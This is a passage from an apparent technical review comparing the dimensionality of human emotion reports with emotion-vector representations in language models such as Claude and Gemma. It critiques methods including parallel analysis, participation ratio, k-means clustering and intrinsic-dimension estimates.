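| Happiness and anxiety | valence | 0.96 |
| Happiness and anger | valence | 0.70 |
| Happiness and sadness | valence | 0.68 |
| Anger and sadness | arousal | 0.27 |
| Anxiety and sadness | arousal | 0.26 |
| Anger and anxiety | little on either | 0.13 |

An effect size of 1 means the two averages are one standard deviation apart. Anger and anxiety are the most informative pair, because valence and arousal can't account for a difference between them. Across 27 studies, the physiological difference between them had an effect size of 0.06, which is indistinguishable from zero. The other pairs of negative emotions didn't differ reliably in physiology either. But people's reports of what they felt did differ, with effect sizes from 0.24 to 1.61.

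The physiological result is a smaller problem for the theory than it looks. Lindquist and colleagues themselves object to combining heart rate, breathing and skin conductance into a single "physiology" score. If anger raised one measure and anxiety another, the combined score could be the same for both, even though each emotion had its own pattern. The behavioural comparisons between negative emotions use only four to six studies each, too few to show much.

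Their argument that the method of inducing emotions, such as films or music, accounts for more variance than the emotion does also doesn't work. They average the effect sizes for each method and get values between 0.45 and 0.81, which are larger than the differences between negative emotions. But the averages include the large differences between happiness and everything else, so they would be high even if all the methods worked equally well.

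### Barrett's constructionist account

Lisa Feldman Barrett, a co-author of that reply, had argued in a 2006 review that the evidence didn't support the assumption that emotions are natural kinds. Panksepp and Izard objected, and Barrett, Lindquist and colleagues (2007) answered them in *Of Mice and Men*, restating her conclusion that the assumption was no longer useful.

She proposes instead that people *construct* emotions by automatically making sense of their core affect with learned concepts such as "anger". Instances of anger needn't look alike. In examples from Lindquist and colleagues, an angry person yells at another driver, calmly explains a rule again to a disobedient child, or sits still and smiles after an insult. Blood pressure might rise, fall or stay the same. On this account, emotions are real in the way that money is, because people share the concepts.

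The two theories imply different statistical models. If anger is a natural kind, it is a hidden cause that makes a racing heart, a scowl and an urge to attack occur together, much as a factor causes the correlations between questionnaire items. If people construct anger, the measurements are ingredients of the emotion and needn't correlate, so anger is closer to a component, which is a weighted sum of those measurements. A correlation between scowling and heart rate across many episodes of anger would favour the first model, but only if learning couldn't explain it. Lindquist and colleagues argue that a concept of fear can set off bodily changes, so even a consistent pattern wouldn't prove that the emotion is inborn.

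That reply makes constructionism hard to refute, because the theory allows for variable responses and can attribute consistent ones to learning. It does make some predictions that could fail, such as that people who lack a concept of anger won't experience anger as a distinct emotion, but heart rate measurements alone don't test them.

Azari, Westlin and colleagues (2020), a group that includes Barrett, analyzed brain scans of 16 people who had listened to 60 scenarios each for happiness, sadness and fear in *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization in the human brain*. A neural network trained with the emotion labels picked the right emotion 46 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing. The researchers then ran a clustering method that didn't use the labels. It found one cluster in eight people, two in six and three in the remaining two,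 and the clusters mixed all three emotions.

These results are compatible. A classifier trained with labels can find a small difference between fear and sadness, while a clustering method finds the largest differences in the scans, which may have nothing to do with emotion. The clusters therefore show only that emotion categories aren't the main source of variation in these scans, and the categories could still be present in the brain. Emotion vectors also start from labels, because researchers average a model's activations over the stories for each emotion word before they look for any structure.

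### Cowen and Keltner's videos

The psychologists Alan Cowen and Dacher Keltner asked how many kinds of feeling people can reliably report. In their study *Self-report captures 27 distinct categories of emotion bridged by continuous gradients* (2017), 853 people in the United States watched short videos from a collection of 2,185. The videos covered a far wider range of situations than earlier studies had.

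Viewers in one group each watched 30 videos and marked which of 34 emotion words, such as awe, amusement and horror, described their reaction. Those in a second group each watched 12 videos and rated them from 1 to 9 on 14 scales, including valence, arousal, effort and safety. A third group chose words freely from a list of about 600.

To count dimensions, Cowen and Keltner used *split-half canonical correlation analysis*. The researcher divides the viewers of each video into two halves and works out how often each half chose each word. This gives two tables, $X$ and $Y$, each with 2,185 rows for the videos and 34 columns for the words. The analysis then looks for one weighted mix of words in each table, such that the two mixes agree as closely as possible across the videos:

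$$(a_1,b_1)=\arg\max_{a,\,b}\;\operatorname{corr}(Xa,\;Yb)$$

The analysis then finds a second pair of mixes uncorrelated with the first, then a third, and so on, up to 34 pairs. Because the two halves contain different people, careless answers in one half can't predict those in the other. The number of pairs that correlate more strongly than expected by chance is the number of separate patterns on which viewers agree.

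The 34 words had 24 to 26 dimensions by this method, depending on how strict the significance test was. The figure of 27 comes from a similar comparison between the marked words and the freely chosen ones.

This count ignores how much variance each dimension explains, so there can be 27 dimensions even if two axes explain a large part of the variance. It also differs from factor analysis in how it treats a word that doesn't correlate with the others. Suppose viewers agree on which videos inspire "awe", but awe doesn't correlate with any of the other 33 words. Factor analysis assigns awe to unique variance, together with random error, and doesn't count it. Canonical correlation counts it as a dimension because the two halves agree. If all 34 words were like this, the same answers would yield no common factors in factor analysis and 34 dimensions in canonical correlation.

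Cowen and Keltner also found that the words predicted the 14 scale ratings well, and much better than the scales predicted the words. They concluded that categories such as awe are more fundamental to reported experience than valence or arousal. Some of this asymmetry may come from the number of measures, because a linear prediction from 14 scales can vary in at most 14 independent ways and so can't reproduce 27 dimensions.

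Reactions to the videos changed gradually from anxiety to fear to horror to disgust, and from calmness to aesthetic appreciation to awe. Valence and dominance also changed smoothly along these paths. Many videos lay between these emotions, so the videos did not fall into 27 separate groups.

### Objections and a second analysis

Barrett and others objected that the method was confirmatory, because the researchers had chosen the 34 words in advance and viewers could only answer yes or no. They recommended continuous ratings and Kaiser's rule. Cowen and Keltner (2018) replied in *Clarifying the Conceptualization, Dimensionality, and Structure of Emotion* that canonical correlation isn't confirmatory, because it estimates the number of dimensions from the answers. They also rejected Kaiser's rule because conventional factor analysis can't determine whether people report a single category, such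 as awe, differently from all the others.

Cowen and Keltner's analysis could have returned five dimensions and didn't, so it isn't confirmatory in the usual sense. But the word list allowed at most 34 dimensions, and a longer list might well have produced more than 27. Their wording, "at least 27", is therefore safer than claiming exactly 27. Kaiser's rule would not have been an improvement, given how it performs in simulations.

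Language may also contribute to the agreement. People learn throughout their lives to apply words like "disgust" the way others do, but they rarely practise rating their arousal from 1 to 9. Viewers could therefore agree more on the words than on the scales even if their feelings weren't organised into categories.

Azari and colleagues reanalysed the same answers. Parallel analysis kept five components, while other rules kept more or all of them. They also tried a topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together, and found no clear best number of topics. They present this as inconsistent with Cowen and Keltner's result, but failing to reduce 34 words to a smaller number is closer to finding 25 dimensions than to finding five.

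They then took the 908 videos whose most popular word was one of nine common ones and tried to predict that word from the 14 scales. A neural network was right 47 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for guessing, so the scales contain much information about the categories but leave many of them hard to tell apart. Clustering on the scales alone gave three groups, one of which mixed videos from six categories, including adoration, awe and romance.

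### Few dimensions from some of the same videos

Han and Adolphs took their 998 videos from Cowen and Keltner's collection, which allows an unusually direct comparison between the two studies. They started with about 70 rating terms, merged synonyms and opposites, and ended with 28 scales. Some scales measured emotions, such as anger, and others measured properties of a feeling, such as how long it lasts. They dropped five scales because the answers were too unreliable.

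They applied six rules for deciding how many factors to keep to each kind of material. The rules disagreed, so they relied more on cross-validation, fitting factors to half of the data and testing them on the other half. They also repeated the analysis with fewer stimuli and fewer scales. For the videos, a fourth factor for safety changed when they removed scales, so they kept three factors. For everyday experiences, the three-factor solution was unstable, so they kept four.

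| Material | Measures | Rule | Number of dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cowen and Keltner's 2,185 videos | 34 words | split-half canonical correlation | 24 to 26 |
| The same videos and answers | 34 words | parallel analysis | 5 |
| 998 of the videos, with new ratings | 23 scales | six rules | 1, 4 or 6; kept 3 |
| About 150 short narratives | 23 scales | six rules | 2 or 3; kept 3 |
| Over 10,000 everyday experiences | 18 scales | six rules | 1, 2, 6 or 8; kept 4 |

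The first two rows use the same answers from the same people, so the drop from about 25 to 5 comes only from the rule for choosing which dimensions to keep. Parallel analysis drops components that carry little variance, while canonical correlation keeps even small patterns if two groups of viewers agree on them.

The choice of scales also limits how many dimensions a study can find. With 23 scales, Han and Adolphs could not have found 27 dimensions under any rule. Merging synonyms lowers the limit further, because a factor needs several related items. If only one scale measures surprise, factor analysis treats whatever distinguishes surprise from other emotions as unique variance, even if it is reliable.

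The material affects which dimensions appear. The everyday experiences dated from the COVID pandemic and produced a factor of fear, anger, disgust and surprise that neither the videos nor the narratives produced. Scores on this factor peaked in early June 2020, soon after the murder of George Floyd, so it may reflect the events of that year more than emotion in general.

The right number of dimensions depends on the research question, so neither three nor 27 is the number of human emotions. There is good reason to use three or four dimensions for a short description that holds up across different materials, but testing whether people can distinguish awe from admiration requires a method that doesn't discard individual words.

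### Dimensions and gaps

Barrett and others described Cowen and Keltner's result as 27 clusters. Cowen and Keltner corrected this in their reply, distinguishing the number of dimensions from how emotional states are distributed along them. They describe the distribution they found as "neither simply clustered nor uniform".

A two-dimensional space can contain sharp clusters. Suppose that every episode of anger lies within 0.1 of the point (−5, 5), every episode of joy within 0.1 of (5, 5), and every episode of sadness within 0.1 of (−5, −5). Two components explain all the variance, but episodes of different emotions are at least 9.8 units apart. This pattern would fit Ekman's basic emotions better than Russell's two-dimensional model, even though it has two dimensions.

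A 27-dimensional space can also be continuous. Suppose each episode has 27 coordinates, drawn independently from the same bell curve. Each component then explains the same 3.7 percent of the variance, but the episodes form a single cloud, densest in the middle, with no gaps.

Sharp categories can require many dimensions. Placing six emotions at equal distances from one another takes five dimensions, and placing 27 takes 26. The low share of variance that two axes account for in Claude could therefore come from many separate kinds of emotion, a continuous space with many dimensions, or something in between.

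| | Separate groups | Gradual transitions |
|---|---|---|
| Few dimensions | three tight groups on a plane | Han and Adolphs |
| Many dimensions | 27 tight groups at equal distances | Cowen and Keltner |

The two studies largely agree about gaps between categories. *Dimensional space of human emotions*, Han's own summary of the study, describes several searches for clusters. If the experiences formed tight groups, the distribution of distances between pairs should have had separate peaks, one for pairs in the same group and others for pairs in different groups, but it did not. K-means clustering mostly failed to recover the categories that the narratives and videos were meant to evoke. Hierarchical clustering also failed, even when limited to the best examples of the basic emotions.

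This is evidence against sharp boundaries in reported experience, but small rating errors on every scale can also make tight groups spread out and possibly merge. The everyday experiences are most vulnerable to this problem because each had only one rater.

### Groups of emotion vectors in Claude

Sofroniew and colleagues sorted Claude's emotion vectors into ten groups with *k-means*, a method in which the researcher chooses the number of groups. The program starts with ten provisional centres, assigns each vector to the nearest centre, and moves each centre to the average of its vectors. It repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then named the groups.

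| Group in Claude | Words | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Exuberant Joy | 20 | happy, excited, optimistic |
| Peaceful Contentment | 9 | calm, safe, patient |
| Compassionate Gratitude | 15 | loving, thankful, hopeful |
| Competitive Pride | 9 | proud, smug, vengeful |
| Playful Amusement | 2 | amused, playful |
| Depleted Disengagement | 15 | bored, tired, depressed |
| Vigilant Suspicion | 3 | paranoid, suspicious, vigilant |
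| Hostile Anger | 25 | angry, annoyed, stubborn |
| Fear and Overwhelm | 41 | afraid, surprised, disgusted |
| Despair and Shame | 32 | sad, guilty, nostalgic |

Four of Ekman's six emotions, "happy", "sad", "angry" and "afraid", are in separate groups. "Surprised" and "disgusted" are both in the group with "afraid". The groups match Ekman's list poorly, but this is weak evidence against it. "Disgusted" has few close synonyms among the 171 words, so it was unlikely to form its own group. "Surprised" has several, including "astonished", "amazed" and "dumbstruck", and a larger number of groups might have separated them from fear.

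The groups make intuitive sense, but k-means would also have divided the gapless 27-dimensional cloud into ten groups. To show that Claude's emotion vectors have real gaps, researchers would need to compare them with a null model, such as 171 random points with the same component variances. They could cluster those points in the same way and check whether the real groups are tighter or farther apart than the random ones. Sofroniew and colleagues don't claim that the vectors have gaps.

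### Which groups recur in Gemma

Hollowell also divided Gemma's emotion vectors into ten groups, and tested how stable the groups were by running k-means from 50 random starting points, or *seeds*. He used the adjusted Rand index to compare the results. It measures how consistently two groupings place the same pairs of emotions together or apart, corrected for chance. A score of 1 means the groups are identical, and 0 means they match no better than chance.

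Gemma's groups from different k-means seeds agreed with one another at 0.686 on average, and the lowest agreement was 0.467. Gemma's groups agreed with Claude's at 0.660 on average, so rerunning k-means on Gemma produces almost as much disagreement as there is between the two models. Hollowell had only one set of groups for Claude, so it isn't clear how stable those are.

The joy, anger and fear groups are similar in Claude and Gemma. Hollowell measured the overlap by dividing the number of words two groups share by the number that appear in at least one of them, which gives 0.83 for joy, 0.68 for anger and 0.63 for fear. All 20 of Claude's joy words are in Gemma's joy group of 24, and all 17 of Gemma's anger words are in Claude's anger group of 25. The fear groups share 27 words, which is nearly all of Gemma's 29 but only two thirds of Claude's 41, mainly because Gemma has a separate group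 for astonishment. Gemma also splits Claude's Despair and Shame into guilt and low mood.

The words that changed groups most often were "infatuated", "paranoid", "mortified", "embarrassed", "restless" and "bored". "Infatuated" has a cosine similarity of 0.548 with "aroused" and no more than 0.28 with any other emotion, so its group depends largely on which group "aroused" is in.

Hollowell also measured what fraction of each emotion's ten nearest neighbours belong to its own group. The average was 0.95 for anger and about 0.89 for fear, but 0.45 for astonishment, which suggests that astonishment is not clearly separated from other groups. The fatigue group has only four members, so each can have at most three neighbours from the group, and its score of 0.28 is close to the maximum possible score of 0.30.

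The pattern fits a space with a few dense regions and gradual transitions between most of them. But the density depends partly on which words are in the list. "Afraid", "scared", "frightened" and "terrified" lie close together because they mean nearly the same thing. A list with one word for fear and ten for awe would have a dense region around awe instead.

The two lines of research also plot different things. In the human studies each point is a video or an experience, while in the studies of Claude and Gemma each point is the average of 1,200 stories about one emotion. Averaging hides any story that lies halfway between fear and anger, and there may have been few such stories anyway, since each prompt asked for one emotion. To look for the kind of gaps Cowen and Keltner looked for, researchers would have to plot single stories, preferably ones written without instructions about which emotion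 to depict.

### Sharper categories in models than in people

*Too Categorical to be Human* does compare single situations. The 72 people described earlier and eight language models rated 270 everyday scenarios on 17 scales, such as pleasantness and effort. The scenarios covered 15 emotions, and each named the emotion the reader was supposed to feel. A scenario's ratings make it a point in a 17-dimensional space, and the scenarios for one emotion form a cloud of points.

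All eight models placed different emotions farther apart than people did, and placed scenarios for the same emotion closer together. A simple classifier for identifying the emotion from the ratings scored 0.26 with the human ratings and between 0.63 and 0.80 with the models' ratings, where 1 is perfect. The models also agreed with one another more than different groups of people did.

The models' emotion concepts are closer to sharply separated groups than people's, which overlap, but representing them does not take more dimensions. People and models all used the equivalent of six or fewer dimensions to describe the whole set of scenarios, and the number was similar for both.

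Disagreement between human raters probably accounts for part of the gap, because it spreads out the ratings for each emotion and makes the emotions harder to identify. The paper reports that its results hold after allowing for sampling noise, and noise would not explain why the models put different emotions farther apart. Naming the emotion, such as guilt, could also have led the models to rate a typical case of it rather than the particular scenario. Without the name, the models' categories overlapped more but were still more distinct than people's.

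Training seems to affect variation within an emotion and distances between emotions separately. In checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, an open model, ratings for the same emotion were too uniform at every stage. But the distances between emotions were smaller than in people after the first stage of training, and grew most during a later stage that used a lot of reasoning text. Further training to make the model an assistant changed little. Sharp categories therefore do not come simply from predicting human text.

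These ratings are the models' answers to questions, not measurements of their activations. A model could give sharply different ratings for guilt and shame even if its activations for them overlapped, because it has to turn those activations into a single number.

### Models and natural kinds

Finding clear groups or gradual transitions among emotion vectors wouldn't show whether human emotions are natural kinds. Ekman would expect fear and anger to form separate groups in a model trained on human writing, because people write about distinct states. Barrett would also expect separate groups, because people write with the concepts "fear" and "anger", and the model learns those concepts from text. Gradual transitions wouldn't refute Ekman, because writers often describe mixed feelings, and an inherited fear mechanism could exist even if the word "fear" had vague borders.

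Lindquist and Lench disagree about whether categories appear in measurements such as heart rate or brain activity, which don't depend on how people interpret their feelings. Language models learn mostly from descriptions that people wrote after interpreting their feelings. In this respect, the groups in Claude and Gemma are more like the self-reports in the meta-analysis, where anger and anxiety differed clearly, than the physiological data, where they did not.

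## How many dimensions emotion vectors have under different definitions

Psychologists designed their retention rules for people answering questionnaires, and the rules can give absurd results for emotion vectors. To use one on Gemma 2 27B, a researcher first has to decide what will replace the people and the questionnaire items. The obvious choice is to replace the people with the 171 emotion words and the items with the 4,608 activation coordinates.

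If a researcher treats the 4,608 coordinates as the items, Kaiser's rule keeps every component that carries more than 1/4,608 of the total variance, or about 0.02 percent. But 171 emotion vectors have at most 170 components, so the average component carries 0.59 percent, 27 times the threshold. Even if the vectors were random numbers, the smallest component would carry about 0.38 percent, so the rule would keep all 170. If the researcher treats the words as the items instead, the threshold rises to 0.58 percent and the rule keeps about half of the components of random vectors.

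Researchers chose the emotion words rather than sampling them at random, and some are near-synonyms, such as "afraid" and "scared". Dobriban's proof that parallel analysis works assumes that people are independent of one another and that the noise is independent across items. Here, the words take the place of people and the coordinates take the place of items. Having far more coordinates than words isn't a problem in itself, because the proof covers data with many more items than people, and parallel analysis tends to work better when there are many items.

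### Independent noise and real activations

Suppose the 171 vectors contained nothing but noise, with the same variance in every coordinate and no correlations between coordinates. Subtracting the grand mean leaves 170 components, and the Marchenko-Pastur edge puts the largest one's share of the variance at about

$$\frac{1}{170}\left(1+\sqrt{\frac{170}{4608}}\right)^2=\frac{1.42}{170}=0.84\%$$

In Gemma 2 27B, PC1, PC2 and PC3 explain 26.7, 13.4 and 11.6 percent of the variance, far above the 0.84 percent edge. The other components share the remaining 48.3 percent, so as many as 57 of them could also exceed the edge. This test could therefore keep up to 60 components, most of them very small.

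The 0.84 percent threshold is also calculated as if all the variance were noise. Hollowell's split-half comparison suggested that noise makes up only 2 or 3 percent of the variance in the full vectors. At 3 percent, the largest component of independent noise would carry about 0.025 percent of the total variance. The average component after PC3 carries 0.29 percent, more than ten times as much, so perhaps all 170 components would exceed this lower threshold.

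The coordinates of real activations aren't independent, however. *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) examined six models on short word tasks, such as finding antonyms. In activations with about 5,000 coordinates, 30 components accounted for 40 to 90 percent of the variance. If the coordinates were independent, 30 components would account for only about 20 percent with 200 prompts, and less with more prompts. Some of this concentration comes from differences between the tasks rather than noise, but emotionally neutral text shows it too. When Hollowell averaged the embedding-table entries for 500 neutral dialogues, three components accounted for half the variance in all six Gemma models.

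Some coordinates are also much noisier than others. Hollowell ran the same stories through Gemma 2 27B at two levels of numerical precision, and the activations barely changed. But in the story where they changed most, one coordinate out of 4,608 accounted for 97.6 percent of the difference. Dobriban's proof for data with far more items than people does not apply to cases like this, because it requires that no item be much noisier than the average.

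Noise produces larger components when it is concentrated in fewer directions. If all the noise lay evenly in only 50 directions, its largest component would carry 4.8 percent of the noise variance instead of 0.84 percent. Ordinary parallel analysis would set the threshold too low for such noise, because it shuffles each coordinate separately. This breaks the correlations between coordinates and spreads the noise over thousands of directions.

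Shadowing, in which a strong factor hides weaker ones, can instead make the threshold too strict, so that parallel analysis keeps too few components. Noise with frequent extreme values had the same effect in Jha's simulations. Emotion vectors have both a dominant first component and correlated noise, so parallel analysis could keep too many components or too few, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

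### Shuffling the emotion labels

A better comparison leaves each story's activations intact and shuffles only the emotion labels. In Hollowell's collection, each of the 100 premises has 2,052 stories, 12 for each emotion. A researcher would shuffle the labels among the stories within each premise, then build 171 vectors as before. The new "fear" vector would average the activations from 1,200 stories about a mixture of emotions, so it would differ from the new "joy" vector only by chance. Repeating this 1,000 times would show how large each eigenvalue can get without any link between labels and stories.

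The shuffled data keep the activations' correlations and unusually large coordinates, so their noise is realistic. Shuffling within premises also leaves every label with 12 stories per premise, as in the real data. Shuffling all 205,200 stories together would give some labels more stories about late flights than others, and these differences in subject matter would inflate the noise.

Shuffling the labels mixes real emotional differences into the noise, but it hardly raises the threshold, because single stories vary far more than the emotion averages do. If noise makes up 3 percent of the variance in the real vectors, the vectors with shuffled labels would have about 3.1 percent of the real vectors' total variance. The researcher would have to compare the eigenvalues themselves, not their shares, because shares always add up to 100 percent, even when the total variance is tiny.

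The stories may not be independent, because the prompt asks Claude for several at once and stories from the same reply may have similar plots or characters. Shuffling them one by one would spread these similarities across labels and make the noise look too small. Keeping all 12 stories for each emotion and premise together when shuffling would avoid this.

No one appears to have published a parallel analysis of emotion vectors, with either shuffled coordinates or shuffled labels. Hollowell has released the activations for individual stories, along with each story's emotion and premise, so other researchers could do the analysis without rerunning Gemma.

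If a component passed, the same difference between emotions would probably appear in new stories written the same way, but that difference might not be important. Doubling the number of stories would halve the noise eigenvalues, so smaller components would pass even though the model hadn't changed. With enough stories, all 170 components might pass, including any that reflect Claude's writing habits.

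### The participation ratio

The *participation ratio* avoids the need for a threshold by measuring how evenly the components share the variance:

$$PR=\frac{\left(\sum_k\lambda_k\right)^2}{\sum_k\lambda_k^2}=\frac{1}{\sum_k s_k^2}$$

Here $\lambda_k$ is a component's eigenvalue and $s_k$ is its share of the variance. The participation ratio is 1 if one component has all the variance and 10 if ten components share it equally. In the earlier example with eight emotions, the shares were 50, 32 and 18 percent. Their squares add up to 0.385, so the participation ratio is 2.6, a little below the example's three axes.

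Hollowell calculated it for the 171 emotion vectors in six Gemma 2 models:

| Model | PC1, share of variance | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2B base | 31.6% | 6.90 |
| 2B tuned | 31.9% | 6.88 |
| 9B base | 29.8% | 7.34 |
| 9B tuned | 29.2% | 7.61 |
| 27B base | 26.7% | 8.39 |
| 27B tuned | 27.3% | 8.27 |

PC1's share fell by almost five percentage points as model size increased, although Hollowell had predicted it would rise. The raw vectors show about the same drop, so the neutral-text cleaning didn't cause it. Model size may not be the whole explanation, because Google trained the 2B and 9B models to imitate a larger model but trained the 27B model from scratch.

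Hollowell gives no margin of error for the participation ratios. Resampling the stories barely changed PC1's share in the 27B base model, and a change of that size would shift the participation ratio by only about 0.03. The choice of stories therefore affects PC1's share far too little to explain the rise of 1.5.

The 8.39 for the 27B base model can be checked by hand. In his first study, Hollowell gives the first three shares as 26.732, 13.379 and 11.604 percent, and their squares add up to

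$$0.0715+0.0179+0.0135=0.103$$

A participation ratio of 8.39 is consistent with the first three components' shares of the variance. It requires the squared shares of all the components to sum to 1/8.39, or 0.119, so the other 167 components must contribute the remaining 0.016. Given the first three shares, the ratio could be anywhere from about 6.4, if a few large components held the rest of the variance, to 9.6, if all 167 shared it equally.

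The check also shows that the small components have little effect on the participation ratio. The first three components account for 86 percent of the sum of squares but only 52 percent of the variance. PC1 alone accounts for 60 percent of the sum, so most of the rise in the participation ratio with model size comes from the fall in PC1's share of the variance. Without PC1, the ratio would be about 10.4 in the smallest base model and 11.2 in the largest.

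These figures also imply that PC4 carries at least 3.4 percent of the variance. Dividing the remaining sum of squared shares, 0.0164, by the remaining variance, 0.483, gives 0.034, which is an average of the remaining shares weighted by their size. PC4 has the largest remaining share, so its share can't be below this average. That minimum is four times the edge for independent noise, and it probably exceeds realistic noise too. If noise made up 3 percent of the total variance and half of it lay along one direction, the noise in that direction would be only 1.5 percent of the total. At least four components in Gemma 2 27B therefore very likely reflect repeatable differences between the emotion averages.

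A participation ratio of 8.39 doesn't mean that eight components hold nearly all the variance. If one component held 30 percent of the variance and 70 others held 1 percent each, the participation ratio would be 10.3, but the first ten components would hold only 39 percent.

### Distances based on classifier accuracy

In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, Choi and Weber found a much higher participation ratio, about 17 for 20 emotions in Gemma 2 9B and between 9 and 14 for 16 emotions in Mistral 7B, depending on the layer and the version of the measure. Twenty points can vary along at most 19 axes and 16 points along at most 15, so the variance in Gemma was spread almost as evenly as possible.

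Hollowell's participation ratio for the same Gemma model was less than half of Choi and Weber's, even though his 171 emotions allowed a ratio as high as 170. The two studies used different texts, but the way Choi and Weber measured distance probably explains much of the gap. They defined the distance between two emotions as the accuracy of a classifier trained to tell them apart. Accuracy can't exceed 100 percent, so once two emotions are easy to separate, moving them farther apart barely changes the measured distance.

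Suppose three emotions lie on a line at 0, 5 and 10, and the texts for each emotion follow a bell curve around it with a standard deviation of 1. A classifier that splits two neighbouring emotions at their midpoint is right 99.4 percent of the time, and one that splits the two end emotions the same way is right almost 100 percent of the time. If we use these accuracies as distances, the three emotions form a triangle with sides of 0.994, 0.994 and 1.000. The participation ratio is 1 for the original positions but 2 for the triangle, which is the maximum for three points.

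If all 20 emotions were equally far apart, there would be 19 equal eigenvalues and a participation ratio of 19. In Gemma, the average accuracy was above 0.9 in every layer, so most distances must have been similar. Choi and Weber also tried doubling the accuracy and subtracting one, which sets the distance to zero when a classifier does no better than chance. The participation ratio remained high. This is unsurprising, because accuracies of 0.90 and 1.00 become distances of 0.80 and 1.00, which are still similar.

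Errors in the accuracies flatten the spectrum further. Choi and Weber used equal numbers of comments for both emotions in a pair and tested each classifier on a fifth of them. The rarest emotion in Gemma had 101 usable comments, so its classifiers were tested on about 40 comments, counting both emotions. At that size, an accuracy of 90 percent has a standard error of almost 5 percentage points. Some of the apparent dimensions may therefore come from chance differences between test sets.

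Choi and Weber attribute part of the flat spectrum to noise and don't claim that 17 is the true number of dimensions. Their alternative map based on cosine distances avoids the ceiling on accuracy, but they don't report a participation ratio for it.

They looked for axes that stand out by dividing each eigenvalue by the next and comparing the result with the same ratio after shuffling the distances among the pairs of emotions. In 16 of Gemma's 42 layers, the ratio of the first eigenvalue to the second was larger than in 95 percent of the shuffled versions. If the layers were independent, chance would produce about two such layers. Neighbouring layers are very similar, so the 16 layers aren't separate pieces of evidence, but the result supports one prominent axis, probably valence.

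The first gap can be large even when the emotions have more than one dimension. With eigenvalues of 10, 3, 3, 3 and 3, for example, the last four axes together carry more than half the variance. The first gap can also be small when there are strong axes. With eigenvalues of 10, 9, 1, 1 and 1, the second axis is almost as strong as the first. Choi and Weber also looked at the later gaps and found no fixed number of dimensions.

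### Intrinsic dimension from nearest neighbours

The participation ratio can overstate the number of coordinates needed when the points lie on a curve. A coiled wire extends in three directions, but a single number, the distance along the wire, is enough to locate any point on it. *TwoNN* (two nearest neighbours) estimates this smaller number, called the intrinsic dimension.

It uses the distance from each point to its nearest neighbour, $r_1$, and to its second-nearest, $r_2$. On a line, doubling the distance from a point takes in about twice as many other points. On a plane it takes in four times as many, and in four dimensions 16 times as many. The more dimensions there are, the sooner a second neighbour turns up after the first. If the points are spread evenly over short distances, a common estimate for $N$ points is

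$$\hat d=\frac{N}{\sum_i\ln(r_{2,i}/r_{1,i})}$$

A point's second-nearest neighbour is typically twice as far away as its nearest in one dimension, 1.41 times as far in two and 1.07 times as far in ten. Hollowell found an intrinsic dimension of about 4.3 in all six Gemma models, which corresponds to a typical ratio of 1.17 between the two distances.

Three words from Hollowell's first study roughly illustrate how this number is calculated. "Afraid" has a cosine of 0.987 with "scared", its nearest neighbour, and 0.983 with "frightened", its second nearest. If the vectors are equally long, "frightened" is 1.14 times as far from "afraid" as "scared" is. The ratio is 1.34 for "joyful", which has cosines of 0.977 with "happy" and 0.959 with "delighted", and 1.20 for "compassionate", which has cosines of 0.965 with "empathetic" and 0.950 with "sympathetic". Putting the three ratios into the formula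 gives an intrinsic dimension of 5.0. Estimates from single words would range widely, from 3.5 for "joyful" to 7.5 for "afraid".

Hollowell reports no uncertainty for the TwoNN estimates. With 171 points, the standard error would be about 0.3 even under ideal conditions, so a small change in local dimension with model size could go undetected.

TwoNN also uses only the distances from each word to its two nearest neighbours, which in this list are usually near-synonyms. It can show how "afraid", "scared" and "frightened" are arranged, but not how many axes separate fear from anger or pride. Pairs of synonyms can also lower the estimate. If a word has one very close synonym and nothing else nearby, its second neighbour is many times farther away than its first, as it would be in a space with very few dimensions. The gap between 4.3 and 8.4 could come from curvature, from the synonyms in the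 list or from both, so it isn't good evidence that Gemma's emotions lie on a curved four-dimensional surface.

### Several counts from the same Reddit comments

Iyer, Koyejo and Shani (2026), in *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations*, made several counts of dimensions using the same data. They gave seven Llama, Gemma and Qwen models 36,308 Reddit comments from GoEmotions, asked for the emotion in each, and recorded the activation at the end of the prompt. They averaged these activations for each of the 27 emotions and for neutral comments. The 28 averages had an *effective rank* of roughly 8 to 12, out of a maximum of 27. Like the participation ratio, effective rank is high when many axes share the variance evenly.

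Iyer and colleagues got a much lower number from the same activations when they looked for groups. They used k-means to sort individual comments into 2 to 35 groups and measured how much closer each comment was to its own group than to the nearest other group. Two groups gave the clearest separation in all seven models. These two groups mostly divided positive comments from negative ones, with a balanced accuracy of 78 to 84 percent.

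Comments within each of the two groups can still differ in many directions, so finding two groups doesn't mean there is only one dimension. Iyer and colleagues make the same distinction and point out that a simple classifier can recover much of the detailed emotion labelling from the activations.

They also asked how many groups k-means needed before its match with the human labels came within 5 percent of its best score:

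| Human labels | Groups needed |
|---|---|
| 28 emotions, including neutral | 13 to 17 |
| 7 broad families | 3 to 6 |
| 4 sentiment classes | 2 to 4 |

The numbers depend on how detailed the labels are, so they can't show which level of detail is natural to the model. The groups also matched the 28 labels poorly. With 28 groups, the best score in each model was between 0.17 and 0.21, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. But comments with different labels from the same family ended up in the same group about twice as often as comments from different families, so many of the mismatches were between related emotions.

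The effective rank of 8 to 12 may be somewhat too high. Only 39 comments have the label "grief", compared with 12,823 neutral ones. If single comments vary as much as single stories, an average over 39 comments has about 31 times as much noise variance as an average over 1,200 stories. Noise in the averages for rare emotions would add variance in many directions and raise the effective rank.

One of the seven models is the tuned version of Gemma 2 9B. Depending on the texts and the measure, researchers have found an intrinsic dimension of about 4.3, a participation ratio of 7.6 and an effective rank between 8 and 12 for this model. Choi and Weber also used a Gemma 2 9B model and found a participation ratio of 17.

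### How many components it takes to tell emotions apart

If the purpose is to identify emotions, it makes more sense to remove components and see when errors appear. Hollowell's matching test, which predicts an emotion's vector in one Gemma model from its vector in another, comes closest to this. He repeated it with only the leading components of the first model's vectors.

| Components kept | Median rank of the right emotion, out of 171 | Right emotion ranked first |
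|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17 | less than half the time |
| 10 | 1 | 74.3% |
| 40 | 1 | 98.8% |

Of the eight checks of this test that Hollowell planned in advance, only cutting the vectors below ten components changed the median rank. Ten components are therefore enough to identify most emotions, and 40 identify nearly all. Many of the emotions that need more than ten probably have close synonyms, since the test counts "scared" as a wrong answer for "afraid". Telling only fear from anger might take far fewer components.

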